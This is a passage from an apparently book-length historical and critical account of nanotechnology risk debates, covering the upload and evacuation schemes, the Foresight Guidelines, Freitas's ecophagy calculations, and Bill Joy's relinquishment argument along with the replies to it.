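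Each person may do almost anything inside the simulation. Its laws of physics make destructive nanomachines impossible, so nobody can commit mass murder. Only a robot can act in the outside world, and its builders have wired it to obey only majority decisions of the uploaded people, who might vote, for example, to colonise the galaxy. Bostrom thought each person might even have a private robot, if engineers could make it unable to endanger the computer everyone lived on.

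A member called den Otter asked whether the many people who would refuse to enter a "virtual reality asylum" would be forced to upload, and Bostrom answered, "Yes." Den Otter also worried that somebody might destroy the robot and trap everyone inside. Bostrom explained that "the robot" was a figure of speech for millions of self-copying probes that would expand the computer in all directions.

Finney denied that the scheme would merge everyone into a single mind, arguing that life inside the computer could be as varied as people liked. He suggested letting a few holdouts live on a South Sea island, provided they had no technology that could threaten the computer. But he could not reconcile the plan with the principle of non-coercion, because people would be "rounded up to be vaporized (and uploaded)". Bostrom liked the island idea and conceded that there would be "this one point of violation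 of individual rights".

It would be a large violation, and a permanent one for anyone who did not believe that an uploaded copy was the same person. Somebody would also have to build the computer, write its laws of physics and gather up the population before the robot began to obey the majority. Bostrom said the scheme was the only way he could think of to have a nearly libertarian society without a guardian or an international government, but its builders would have acted as both until the system was running.

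Yudkowsky's plan followed from his argument about islands and seas. If a planet can turn into a sea of hostile machines, he reasoned, people should leave it before the machines become available. In *NANO*, Yudkowsky (1997) imagined that Drexler, "for example", developed nanotechnology in a hidden laboratory. In the dictator phase, Drexler would consult no one. He would disable all nuclear weapons, strengthen people's bodies if there was an obvious, safe way to do it, build himself a fortress and only then announce what he had.

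During the monopoly phase that followed, people could debate, but Drexler alone would have the technology. His machines would build a space colony for each city and send it off the Earth. They would also build a transport system between the colonies, and a huge number of spare colonies for individuals and fringe groups. The material could come from the sea floor or perhaps the asteroids. Collecting farmers from the countryside would be harder. Once the Earth was empty, the colonies would circle the Sun at least ten million miles from any planet and 100,000 miles from each other. Drexler would then make nanotechnology freely available and abdicate.

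The distance between colonies was supposed to favour defence. With so little material in between, hostile replicators could never accumulate there in large numbers and would have to travel as isolated spores, which each colony's immune system could destroy. Yudkowsky considered this separation more or less the smallest change that would make such defences work, and thought the result would be survivable "if not safe".

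Yudkowsky acknowledged that evacuating the Earth would require dictatorial powers and that some colonies would destroy themselves with foolish experiments. One man could hardly do all the design work, and he wondered how small the "Nano King's Court" could be. He also feared that a single colony might be able to wipe out a thousand others in a surprise attack. Spacing the colonies 100,000 miles apart would give little protection, since light crosses that distance in about half a second. The plan also offered no way to make Drexler abdicate. If Feynman was right that the path to diamond would be long, no hidden laboratory could have begun the plan.

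Finney did not expect the first groups with nanotechnology to try either scheme, because the engineering would be enormous and few people would be arrogant enough to reorganise the whole of human society. He thought they would more probably start work on shields, much as Drexler had proposed in 1986, and he still found this more plausible than the extreme scenarios on the list.

Finney had also read in the Foresight Institute's newsletter that the institute was ready to move on from persuading people that nanotechnology was possible. It now wanted to discuss the dangers and which kinds of development would give people the best chance of surviving them. Finney suspected that a wider public would choose a more controlled future than the extropians wanted, with less access to the technology, but he thought people deserved a voice in the future they would live in.

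## The Foresight Guidelines and Freitas's calculation of how fast replicators could spread

The Foresight Institute took up that discussion at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. It ran the workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research foundation in Palo Alto chaired by Neil Jacobstein. Twelve people took part, including Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and James Bennett. They drafted rules for developing molecular manufacturing safely, although no one was close to being able to build a replicator.

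Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, was also there. He wrote in *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2001) that the participants agreed on more than one might have expected. Like Drexler in 1986, they thought suppression would fail and leave the work to rogue states. They believed that regulation combined with Kantrowitz's "weapon of openness" could still control the risks. They expected the rules to change as the technology did, so they considered it far too early for legislation.

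In a January 2000 talk at Stanford, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein explained why they had started so soon. He feared that governments would notice a danger and regulate by reflex, and he wanted researchers to have sensible rules of their own before that happened.

The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready to publish when Bill Joy's article appeared in *Wired* that April and brought self-copying machines to wide public attention. Freitas reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. Joy, invited to comment, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. In June the Foresight Institute published version 3.7, the first public version, as the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*. Zyvex, the Texas company where Merkle and Freitas worked, was the first firm to support it. In Foresight's press release, *Foresight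 Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle argued that democracies should keep up vigorous research, partly to "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

### How the rules work

The most important rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The Foresight Guidelines listed several ways to prevent this and recommended that designers combine them.

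One safeguard was to make a replicator depend on a fuel or component that does not exist in nature, like the artificial "vitamins" Drexler had proposed in 1986. If an escaped machine carried enough of the substance for ten copies, it and its descendants could make only ten copies in total. The size of the outbreak would depend on how much of the substance escaped and hardly at all on how fast the machines worked.

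Another was the broadcast architecture, in which a replicator carries no plans of its own. A central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each step as they receive it. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler had suggested sending the signals as pressure pulses through the surrounding fluid. Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, whose nucleus sends copies of genetic instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. A constructor that escaped would still have its tools but no instructions for using them. Leaving out stored plans also makes the constructor smaller and lets its operators switch it quickly to a new product. Because anyone who controlled the transmitter would control the machines, the drafters also wanted developers to encrypt the instructions against theft and piracy.

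The drafters proposed a different use of encryption to prevent evolution. When a cell copies its genes, an error usually changes one small part of the instructions. Most errors are harmless or harmful, but occasionally one helps the organism, and its descendants multiply. The drafters wanted any replicator that did carry its own plans to store them in a code that a single copying error would turn into nonsense. A damaged machine would then fail to reproduce, so there would be no slightly altered offspring for natural selection to act on. The designer would have to choose the code carefully, because with some ciphers one wrong digit spoils only one digit of the decoded message.

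Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle quote, found this part of the guidelines the most interesting. He wondered whether cells had evolved some form of encryption to stop viruses from hijacking them. He also thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but he said developers could relax them with experience.

The drafters added further precautions. Designers could run the control signals through the whole device, so that a broken-off part would not work alone, and could give each machine a date on which it would stop working. Replicating systems would keep records that investigators could use to trace them. Experiments with mutation would stay inside sealed laboratories of the kind Drexler had described in 1986.

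Combining safeguards is a good way to prevent accidents. If three safeguards fail independently, each once in a thousand escapes, all three will fail together only once in a billion. Combining them would not prevent a deliberate attack, because the attacker would leave them all out.

### Self-regulation, and the example of Asilomar

The drafters wanted only the laws needed to keep the technology safe. Anyone could have the products of molecular manufacturing unless the products endangered global security, but only developers who had agreed to the guidelines would get the means to create new ones. Insurers could offer discounts to companies that certified their compliance. Courts would deal with accidents and misuse. Later versions of the guidelines might add laboratory certificates and random inspections.

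Governments and companies that refused to comply would, "if possible", lose access to the patents, technology and markets of those that complied. This would put pressure on a country that needed the others' technology, but much less on one that already had its own factories and could make nearly everything from local materials, as Gubrud expected such countries to do.

The group did not endorse a treaty, although its members saw reasonable arguments on both sides. Like Admiral Jeremiah, they feared that countries that obeyed the rules would fall behind. They argued that even if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would still develop the technology.

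The same arithmetic also counts against the guidelines, because if 99.99 per cent of developers build in every safeguard, the other 0.01 per cent can still make a dangerous replicator. Freitas and Merkle answered that a ban would hold back the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences, whereas the guidelines would not. That difference is real, but it means that protection from an attacker would depend on those defences rather than on the guidelines.

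The drafters took genetic engineering as their model. In the early 1970s the biologist Paul Berg postponed an experiment with a tumour virus and a common gut bacterium after colleagues warned that it might create an infectious cancer. In 1974 Berg and others called for a pause in the riskiest research. The following year scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre near Monterey, to work out precautions, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much American medical research, issued guidelines. These combined physical barriers with "biological containment", which meant using organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the vitamin rule applies the same idea to machines.

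The NIH guidelines bound only researchers who received public money, but many private companies submitted their experiments for review anyway. The NIH relaxed the rules when the feared epidemics did not occur. The Foresight group concluded from this that scientists could prepare for a danger and regulate themselves effectively.

The comparison with Asilomar gives some reason for optimism about accidents, although the feared epidemics may not have happened because the experiments were never very dangerous. Unlike the Foresight group, the biologists were already doing the work and could stop, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. The Foresight Institute had no such power over the governments and companies that might one day build assemblers. The Asilomar precautions also did nothing about the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which grew during the same years.

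### Later versions

In version 4, released in 2004, Jacobstein turned the guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users would rate their own compliance with each item from zero to five. The Foresight Institute hoped this would make its loose recommendations something organisations could measure, but it did not propose that anyone check the scores.

The technical advice changed more. Drexler and Phoenix had by then argued that molecular manufacturing needed no free-roaming replicators, so the new version advised developers not to use self-replicating machines at all. It kept the older safeguards for any that someone built anyway. It also distinguished the manufacturing technology from its military uses, and said that it would be wrong to put all of molecular manufacturing into a weapons treaty but that adding particular weapons might be appropriate.

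The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt found two tensions in the scorecards. They called for minimal regulation but also for penalties closely matched to each risk, and in her experience detailed rules soon become long. They also described self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet nearly half the guidelines dealt with it. The second tension is less serious than it looks, because an unlikely event can deserve a lot of attention if it might destroy the biosphere.

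The guidelines had little effect on law. Freitas and Merkle report that the guidelines helped shape an amendment to the 2003 American nanotechnology bill, which called for a study of self-replicating machines, encryption and defences. The final act required only a study of "molecular self-assembly". In the sixth version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines harder for organisations to accept.

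### Freitas's heat limit

The guidelines did not estimate how fast an outbreak would spread if the safeguards failed. Freitas (2000) tried to do so in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He called the eating of the environment "ecophagy", a term he preferred to "gray goo".

Freitas first considered how much material would be available to replicators made of diamond-like material, which would get both their carbon and their energy from living things. He estimated the mass of all life on Earth at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about 23 per cent of it carbon. That would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators.

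The simplest replicator he could imagine had about 70 million atoms and weighed 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. With two arms, each putting about a million molecules a second into place, it might copy itself in 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing slowed the replicators down, the time to consume the living world would be

time = copying time × ln(final mass ÷ starting mass) = 100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 s

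which is a little over two hours. This assumes that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. If every machine has to be complete before it begins copying, the process takes about 109 doublings, or three hours.

The replicators would also have to reach their food. They would need about a month to cover the Earth if they were released in one place and drifted on the wind at ten metres a second. But releasing them at a million evenly spaced places could cut this to 40 minutes, so Freitas did not regard distance as a reliable limit on their spread.

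He thought heat would be harder to avoid. Building with molecules gives off energy, and Drexler had estimated about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product in systems not designed for efficiency. If the replicators released this heat quickly, the Earth's surface would warm until it radiated the extra energy into space. Freitas worked out the shortest possible time for the last doubling, when the machines would be most numerous, at a given surface temperature *T*:

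time = *E* ÷ (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*)

Here *E* is the energy released and *P* is the power of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The other term is the heat radiated by a globe of radius *R*, where ε measures how well its surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. Without replicators, this simplified Earth would have an average temperature of 281 kelvins, or 8°C.

| Average surface temperature | Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
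|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 4°C | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | 19°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 47°C | 39°C | about 6 weeks | about 1 hour |
| 100°C | 92°C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

The amount of heat is the same in every row of a column, so replicators that finish sooner must release it at a higher rate and make the Earth hotter. Freitas therefore expected fast replicators to be easier to detect. A slow outbreak would take about 20 months and warm the Earth by about four degrees, which is close to the smallest warming he thought climate scientists would detect immediately. A fast one would heat the surface to the boiling point of water in its last 12 days, and any further heating would boil the living things the replicators were consuming.

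The figure of 20 months is probably too long. It corresponds to 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total, although Freitas assumed that less than a quarter of that matter could become machines. Elsewhere in the paper he put the energy stored in all living things at about 10²³ joules. With four degrees of warming, the Earth would radiate that much extra heat in about four months. Faster replication would still produce more warming, but defenders would have less time to respond.

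The limit also depends on the replicators being inefficient. Drexler thought that engineers might eventually reduce the wasted energy to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which could allow the last doubling to take 17 minutes without boiling anything. Freitas replied that no known design could do this, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably waste a lot of energy. His argument is therefore stronger for early replicators than for mature ones.

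Heat would not slow the early part of an outbreak either. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until they have warmed the Earth to 27°C. If they started in enough places, they would complete these first 95 doublings in under three hours and consume only 0.001 per cent of the living world. Freitas calculated that the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Defenders would still have nearly all living things left to save when the slower phase began, though a long period at 19 degrees above normal would probably kill many of them.

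An attacker might instead keep the replicators slow enough to hide their heat. Freitas thought such an outbreak would take many years, during which plants would grow back. To outpace this regrowth, the replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year, and people might find them first by sampling soil and water.

### Dust in the air, and deliberate attacks

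Of the replicators in Freitas's paper, "gray dust" would give the shortest warning. It would float in the air, run on sunlight and take its carbon from carbon dioxide rather than from living things. Freitas calculated that the most effective size was about half a thousandth of a millimetre across, since anything smaller would have too little shielding against ultraviolet light. The machines would dim sunlight by 1 per cent after 1.85 days and block it out after 2 days. If nobody noticed them until the 1 per cent dimming, people would have about three and a half hours to respond.

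Freitas thought that improved versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories might detect the cloud when it had less than a hundred-millionth of its final mass. That would be a million times more sensitive than detection at 1 per cent, but because the cloud grows exponentially, the warning would lengthen only to about 14 hours.

Freitas proposed clearing gray dust from the air with an enormous net of carbon fibres. Machines that could not copy themselves would carry pieces of the net, with an 88-kilogram load launched from each of a million sites, roughly one for every town. They could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day, although he noted that the operators would need procedures for birds and insects with dust in their airways. Once the dust had darkened the sky, it would have no spare sunlight and would stop growing exponentially, giving the defenders a chance to catch up.

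Freitas considered a deliberate attack harder to stop than an outbreak of machines that simply fed and multiplied. The attacker would first let the replicators multiply quietly, then order them all to stop copying and start destroying. During the build-up, the defenders could use large stocks of machines made in advance. These would need no energy for copying or hiding, and it is usually easier to wreck a complex machine than to build one. Freitas gave a condition for holding the attackers' numbers steady:

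mass of defenders ≥ (time to find and disable one attacker ÷ attacker's copying time) × mass of attackers

If it takes ten seconds to find and disable a machine that copies itself every 100 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. But when the attackers are rare or well hidden, finding them could take much longer, and the defenders would need far more machines.

Once the destruction started, preparation would be the defenders' only advantage. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of hostile machines spread through a human body could kill the person in one second, while a milligram would take about 60 years. To find an infestation while it was that small, he imagined 100 billion inspecting machines in each person, checking every cell once a day. Inspecting the cells of all the world's plants, animals and other complex organisms about once a year would take 10²¹ machines.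 These would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly as much power as ten large power stations produce.

### Who would keep watch

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on "artificial life" experiments in non-biological hardware, meaning machines that could forage and copy themselves without help. He exempted computer simulations, and he also exempted biological experiments because the NIH guidelines already covered them. He wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously in infrared, so that new, fast-growing hot spots could be investigated. Existing climate-observation programmes might provide a start. For the longer term, he proposed research into defences and ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones. Routine sampling of land, sea and air might also be needed as nanotechnology advanced.

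The satellites, like those that Bradbury considered, are the most practical proposal because they would not have to wait for nanotechnology. The defences would need nanotechnology about as advanced as the attackers', which leaves the dangerous gap that Drexler recognised in 1986. Freitas improved on Drexler's shields in one respect, by relying mainly on defenders that could not copy themselves and so could not cause an outbreak. But somebody would have to make them in huge numbers, place them around the world and keep them ready even if no attack came for decades. He wrote of "policing authorities" but did not say who would appoint them or what they could do in a country that refused entry.

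Freitas concluded that every case he had examined seemed to allow early detection "by vigilant monitoring". With gray dust, however, a weekend's lapse in monitoring might be enough to allow a disaster. His inspecting machines would also have access to every living body, which would give whoever ran them more power than any police force has had.

Freitas and Merkle replied to some of these concerns in 2004. They accepted that criminals and hostile states would break any rule, and saw this as a reason to improve monitoring and prepare defences in advance. They wanted to ban only the most dangerous replicators and regulate safer machines more lightly, much as governments treat highway flares differently from plastic explosives. They compared the response to an outbreak with firefighting, which starts with a household extinguisher and escalates to fleets of aircraft if necessary. The comparison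 is imperfect, because fire brigades have had centuries of practice and fires are not designed to exploit gaps in their defences.

By 2006 Jacobstein also accepted that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He still thought professional ethics were an important first line of defence, because colleagues might notice unsafe work that an inspector would miss. He favoured an artificial immune system to stop a determined attacker, but warned that an enemy might make it attack the people it protected, as the body's immune system does in autoimmune disease. He wanted several layers of security that engineers would keep improving. Joy, whose comments had helped improve the guidelines, had already called the kind of shield Freitas wanted "outlandishly dangerous".

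## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy did not trust shields, so the only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant giving up the pursuit of certain dangerous kinds of knowledge and technology. In 2000 he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had helped to found. Programmers knew him for the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and for his part in the Java language. The Foresight Institute's members had discussed the same dangers for more than a decade without attracting much outside attention. Joy's warning was harder to ignore because he was already famous in Silicon Valley and it appeared in *Wired*, which usually celebrated new technology.

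Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, and in 1989 he told Foresight's first nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, and he turned to other things. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would merge with robots. The following summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from individual molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers would be a million times more powerful than the personal computers of 2000. He also concluded that somebody would quite probably make the breakthrough to assemblers within 20 years, but no one built an assembler in that time.

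### The argument for giving up knowledge

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as GNR because all three might produce things that copy themselves. His essay is partly a memoir, but its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. GNR technologies can produce things that copy themselves, so a small accident or attack can grow into an enormous one.
2. They depend on knowledge more than on rare materials or large plants, so individuals and small groups will be able to misuse them.
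3. Nobody can recall knowledge once it has spread.
4. Defences would be unreliable, and building them would create dangers as bad as the ones they were for.
5. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the rest.
6. People should therefore stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them.

The first two premises separate GNR from older weapons. One self-copying robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Governments had built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, using scarce materials and closely guarded information, but companies were developing GNR for profit. Joy feared what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he told Casey Walker that design work would increasingly move onto computers and that the barrier to making such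 things would fall until it disappeared.

Joy feared that an active shield might attack the biosphere. He also doubted that anyone could build shields in time, and expected the research to have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He told Walker that attackers have the advantage because "defense has to be perfect". A defender must stop every virus, including those nobody has seen before, because an attacker needs only one to get through.

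Joy overstated the danger when he wrote that nothing could prevent a shield from attacking the biosphere. The non-replicating defenders that Freitas proposed the same year could do only limited damage if they malfunctioned. A defence also does not have to be perfect against a threat that spreads slowly, because people can contain an outbreak after it starts. But Joy's demand for a perfect defence is reasonable for a replicator that could destroy nearly everything before anyone responded.

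To show how much was at stake, Joy cited two estimates of the chance of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie had put it at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Leslie's figure comes from his book *The End of the World* (1996), which discusses many kinds of threat. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers the next five centuries, a period Joy did not mention.

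Leslie thought that anyone who accepted the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument should put the risk considerably higher. Carter held that we should be reluctant to believe we are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live, which is a reason to doubt that humanity has a very long future. As Joy acknowledged in a note, this argument cannot produce an estimate by itself, but only gives a reason to revise an existing one. Neither Leslie's figure nor Kurzweil's measures how much of the danger would remain if people gave up GNR.

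### Precedents and inspectors

Joy based his hopes on arms control, though one of his two main examples was a failure. In 1946 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States presented a version of this proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, but the members never adopted it. By 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Joy concluded that the chance to prevent an arms race is brief. He also thought that momentum had kept the Manhattan Project going after the defeat of Germany, the enemy that had prompted it.

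Joy's hopeful example was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for rogue states and terrorists to copy, so a country that invents them may be arming its enemies. Joy saw the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as the same restraint written into law, and he hoped people could make a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies. The arms-control writer Sean Howard later opened a draft treaty on nanotechnology with a quotation from Joy.

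The biological weapons example only partly supports Joy's proposal. The United States gave up the weapons while its scientists went on studying the same germs, but Joy wanted to limit knowledge as well. The Soviet germ-weapons programme had also shown how easily a state could cheat. Even without the treaty, Joy's reasoning still holds that a leading country may be safer not developing an invention that everybody else can easily copy.

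Joy admitted that relinquishment would be hard to verify. GNR does not divide clearly into civilian and military work, and companies would be doing most of it. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", with checks on computer networks as well as laboratories. The comparison was optimistic, since the biological convention had no inspectors. He suggested new protections for intellectual property to make companies more willing to accept inspection, but still expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

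Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. They would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction and would report violations, even at high personal cost. An early press report, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, took the warning seriously but doubted that his verification system was practical.

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, but he did not put it to the same test. He rejected shields because they would have to be perfect, yet if one person with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe, verification would have to be nearly perfect too. His best answer is that before a technology exists, inspectors may need to watch only the few well-equipped laboratories able to develop it, whereas afterward they would have to watch everyone.

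### The cost of stopping

Max More, the extropian leader, replied in May with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that Joy had ignored years of work on these dangers, and he considered relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised enormous benefits and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He argued that partial compliance would be worse than none, because responsible people would disarm and leave the most powerful tools to those driven by hatred or a desire for power. Drexler had objected to local bans in 1986 for much the same reason. More also thought that forcing everyone to comply would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. He wanted open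 societies to speed up their research instead, so that they could defend themselves.

His moral objection was that people were already dying of things GNR might cure. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that we tolerate because people die one at a time. About 50 million people a year were dying around 2000, so if GNR could have prevented a fifth of those deaths, about 100 million more people would have died during a ten-year delay.

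Joy could accept that figure and still defend the delay, because a hundred million people were less than 2 per cent of the world's population. On a simple count of lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everybody dying by two percentage points. That seems a modest reduction if the risk was anything like 30 per cent. Max More would not have accepted this reasoning. He wrote that mere survival was not enough, and that he might reject relinquishment even if it improved the odds, because he valued progress and the free search for knowledge.

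More also considered the chance of success to be practically zero. Suppose the risk of extinction is *N* if nobody tries relinquishment, *S* if the world tries it and succeeds, and *F* if the world tries it and fails. Trying then reduces the risk only if

chance of success > (*F* − *N*) ÷ (*F* − *S*)

If *N* is 30 per cent, *S* is 5 per cent and *F* is 40 per cent, relinquishment needs at least a 29 per cent chance of success. If a failed attempt would raise the risk only to 31 per cent, a 4 per cent chance is enough. More and Joy gave no such figures, but the example shows that the required chance of success depends heavily on how much harm a failed attempt would do.

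Max More expected relinquishment to do great harm because responsible people would lose their means of defence. But if Joy was right that no good defence exists, they would lose little, at least against a terrorist with a replicator. More's argument is stronger for rival states, because a country that fell far behind might be unable to resist conquest even if nobody could defend against replicators.

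### Giving up less

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and had often defended him against people who called the technologies impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He expected self-copying nanomachines to take at least ten years and probably more than twenty.

Kurzweil argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology because it was not a single project. Engineers throughout industry were making things smaller for many different reasons, and nanotechnology was the inevitable result. He also argued that people could not keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, since medicine, for example, depended on chemistry, physics and computing. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society, to make this point. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers could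 not be separated, but thought the benefits were much greater.

Kurzweil argued that a country that gave up technological progress would commit economic suicide. He thought a broad ban would also drive the work underground, beyond the influence of ethics or regulation, and might leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and that even this would probably fail.

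Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field continues. His example was the Foresight Guidelines' rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own instructions. He wanted regulators too, along with defensive technologies that would work like immune systems and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He knew that surveillance would conflict with privacy, and mentioned the controversy over Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting email.

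Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences had improved as the viruses did. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He granted that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but thought this supported his case, because people release them more readily when they are not deadly and others put less effort into stopping them. He expected a far more intense response to a replicator that could kill on a large scale.

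Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses leaves much of Joy's argument unanswered. Antivirus companies learn from the first infected machines, and the owners of those machines can restore their files or buy another computer. People might not get a second chance against a deadly replicator. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss 2003), Joy said people were lucky that nobody had released a virus that erased disk drives. He was mistaken, because a virus called CIH had wiped data from many computers in 1999. The networks survived it, which gives Kurzweil some support.

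Kurzweil's warning about underground work is more convincing for governments than for terrorists. A hidden group can use published discoveries, but it will find original research much harder. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money and trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 made nobody seriously ill. A ban might slow such groups more than anyone else, because they would have fewer published results to copy. A government, however, can hide a large programme and staff it with good scientists, as the Soviet Union did.

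Kurzweil also helped Joy's case by conceding that the broadcast architecture could not work in living organisms, which carry their own instructions in their genes. Biotechnology would therefore lack one of the best safeguards available to nanotechnology, at least until engineers could replace DNA. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. This made fine-grained relinquishment weakest for biotechnology, the part of GNR closest to existing.

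### Brakes outside the laboratory

Joy wrote that society was rushing into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought he had overlooked the ways society restrains technology. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that technologies and societies shape each other, and that forecasters who look only at the technology miss the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that can slow it down or change its direction.

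Nuclear power was one of their examples. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat people's houses and drive their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because of technical problems, costs and public opposition.

Genetically modified food, a more recent case, had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers put its makers on the defensive. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it contaminated other crops.

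Brown and Duguid also thought Joy had treated self-copying too much in isolation. The economist Thomas Malthus's eighteenth-century argument about population growth implied that by 2000 there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Malthus had not foreseen that farming would improve or that people in cities would want smaller families.

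Replicators depend on their surroundings as well. Brown and Duguid cited Merkle's view that a replicator as adaptable as living things would be very hard to design. They concluded that the first self-copying machines would be weak, and that people could stop them by controlling the conditions they needed. Laboratories also monitor each other, which makes a release easier to trace and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures.

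They did not think any of this would happen automatically. They wanted people to put as much energy into inventing new institutions as into new technology, and gave the agencies of the early atomic age as a model. They also warned that exaggerating a danger can do harm. Malthus's forecasts had helped to justify harsh laws against the poor, and exaggerated fear of GNR might lead people to treat civil liberties as a luxury.

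Brown and Duguid's examples are most relevant to companies, which need customers, permits and a good reputation. A boycott can ruin a seed business but would not stop a terrorist or a secret military laboratory. Society also needs time to react. People had two centuries to prove Malthus wrong, while the gray dust that Freitas described would black out the Sun in two days. Many of the nuclear institutions that Brown and Duguid praised came after Hiroshima, and they did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

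Joy agreed with them that new institutions were needed. He had told Walker that society had no way to make collective decisions about these technologies and would have to develop one. He thought technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture. He did not explain how he got this figure, but if he was even roughly right, the institutions might be developed too late.

Brown and Duguid's case was weakest on artificial intelligence. They wrote that computer science was still almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited experts at a robotics conference in 2000 who rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Computers now hold fluent conversations, so Joy's fears about intelligent machines look more reasonable than they did in 2001. But Brown and Duguid were right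 to warn that nobody had laid out a detailed route from simulated nanomachines to real ones.

They did not want readers to dismiss Joy. They observed that people like Oppenheimer can become "self-unfulfilling prophets", whose warnings cause others to prevent the disaster, so if Joy turned out to be wrong, it might be because people had listened to him.

### Accident or malice

The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel had known Drexler since the late 1970s, and *Engines of Creation* had left him depressed about gray goo for months. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) answered Joy's essay almost line by line and with some sympathy. He expected humanity to muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

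Toth-Fejel had worked on self-copying machines for his master's thesis and thought Joy greatly underestimated how hard they were to build. Von Neumann had described the logic of such machines half a century earlier, but nobody had put it into practice. A 1980 NASA study concluded that they would be very powerful and might be easy to build, but it could not show that building them would be easy. Toth-Fejel thought gray goo would be even harder to build, and he did not expect anyone to make it by accident.

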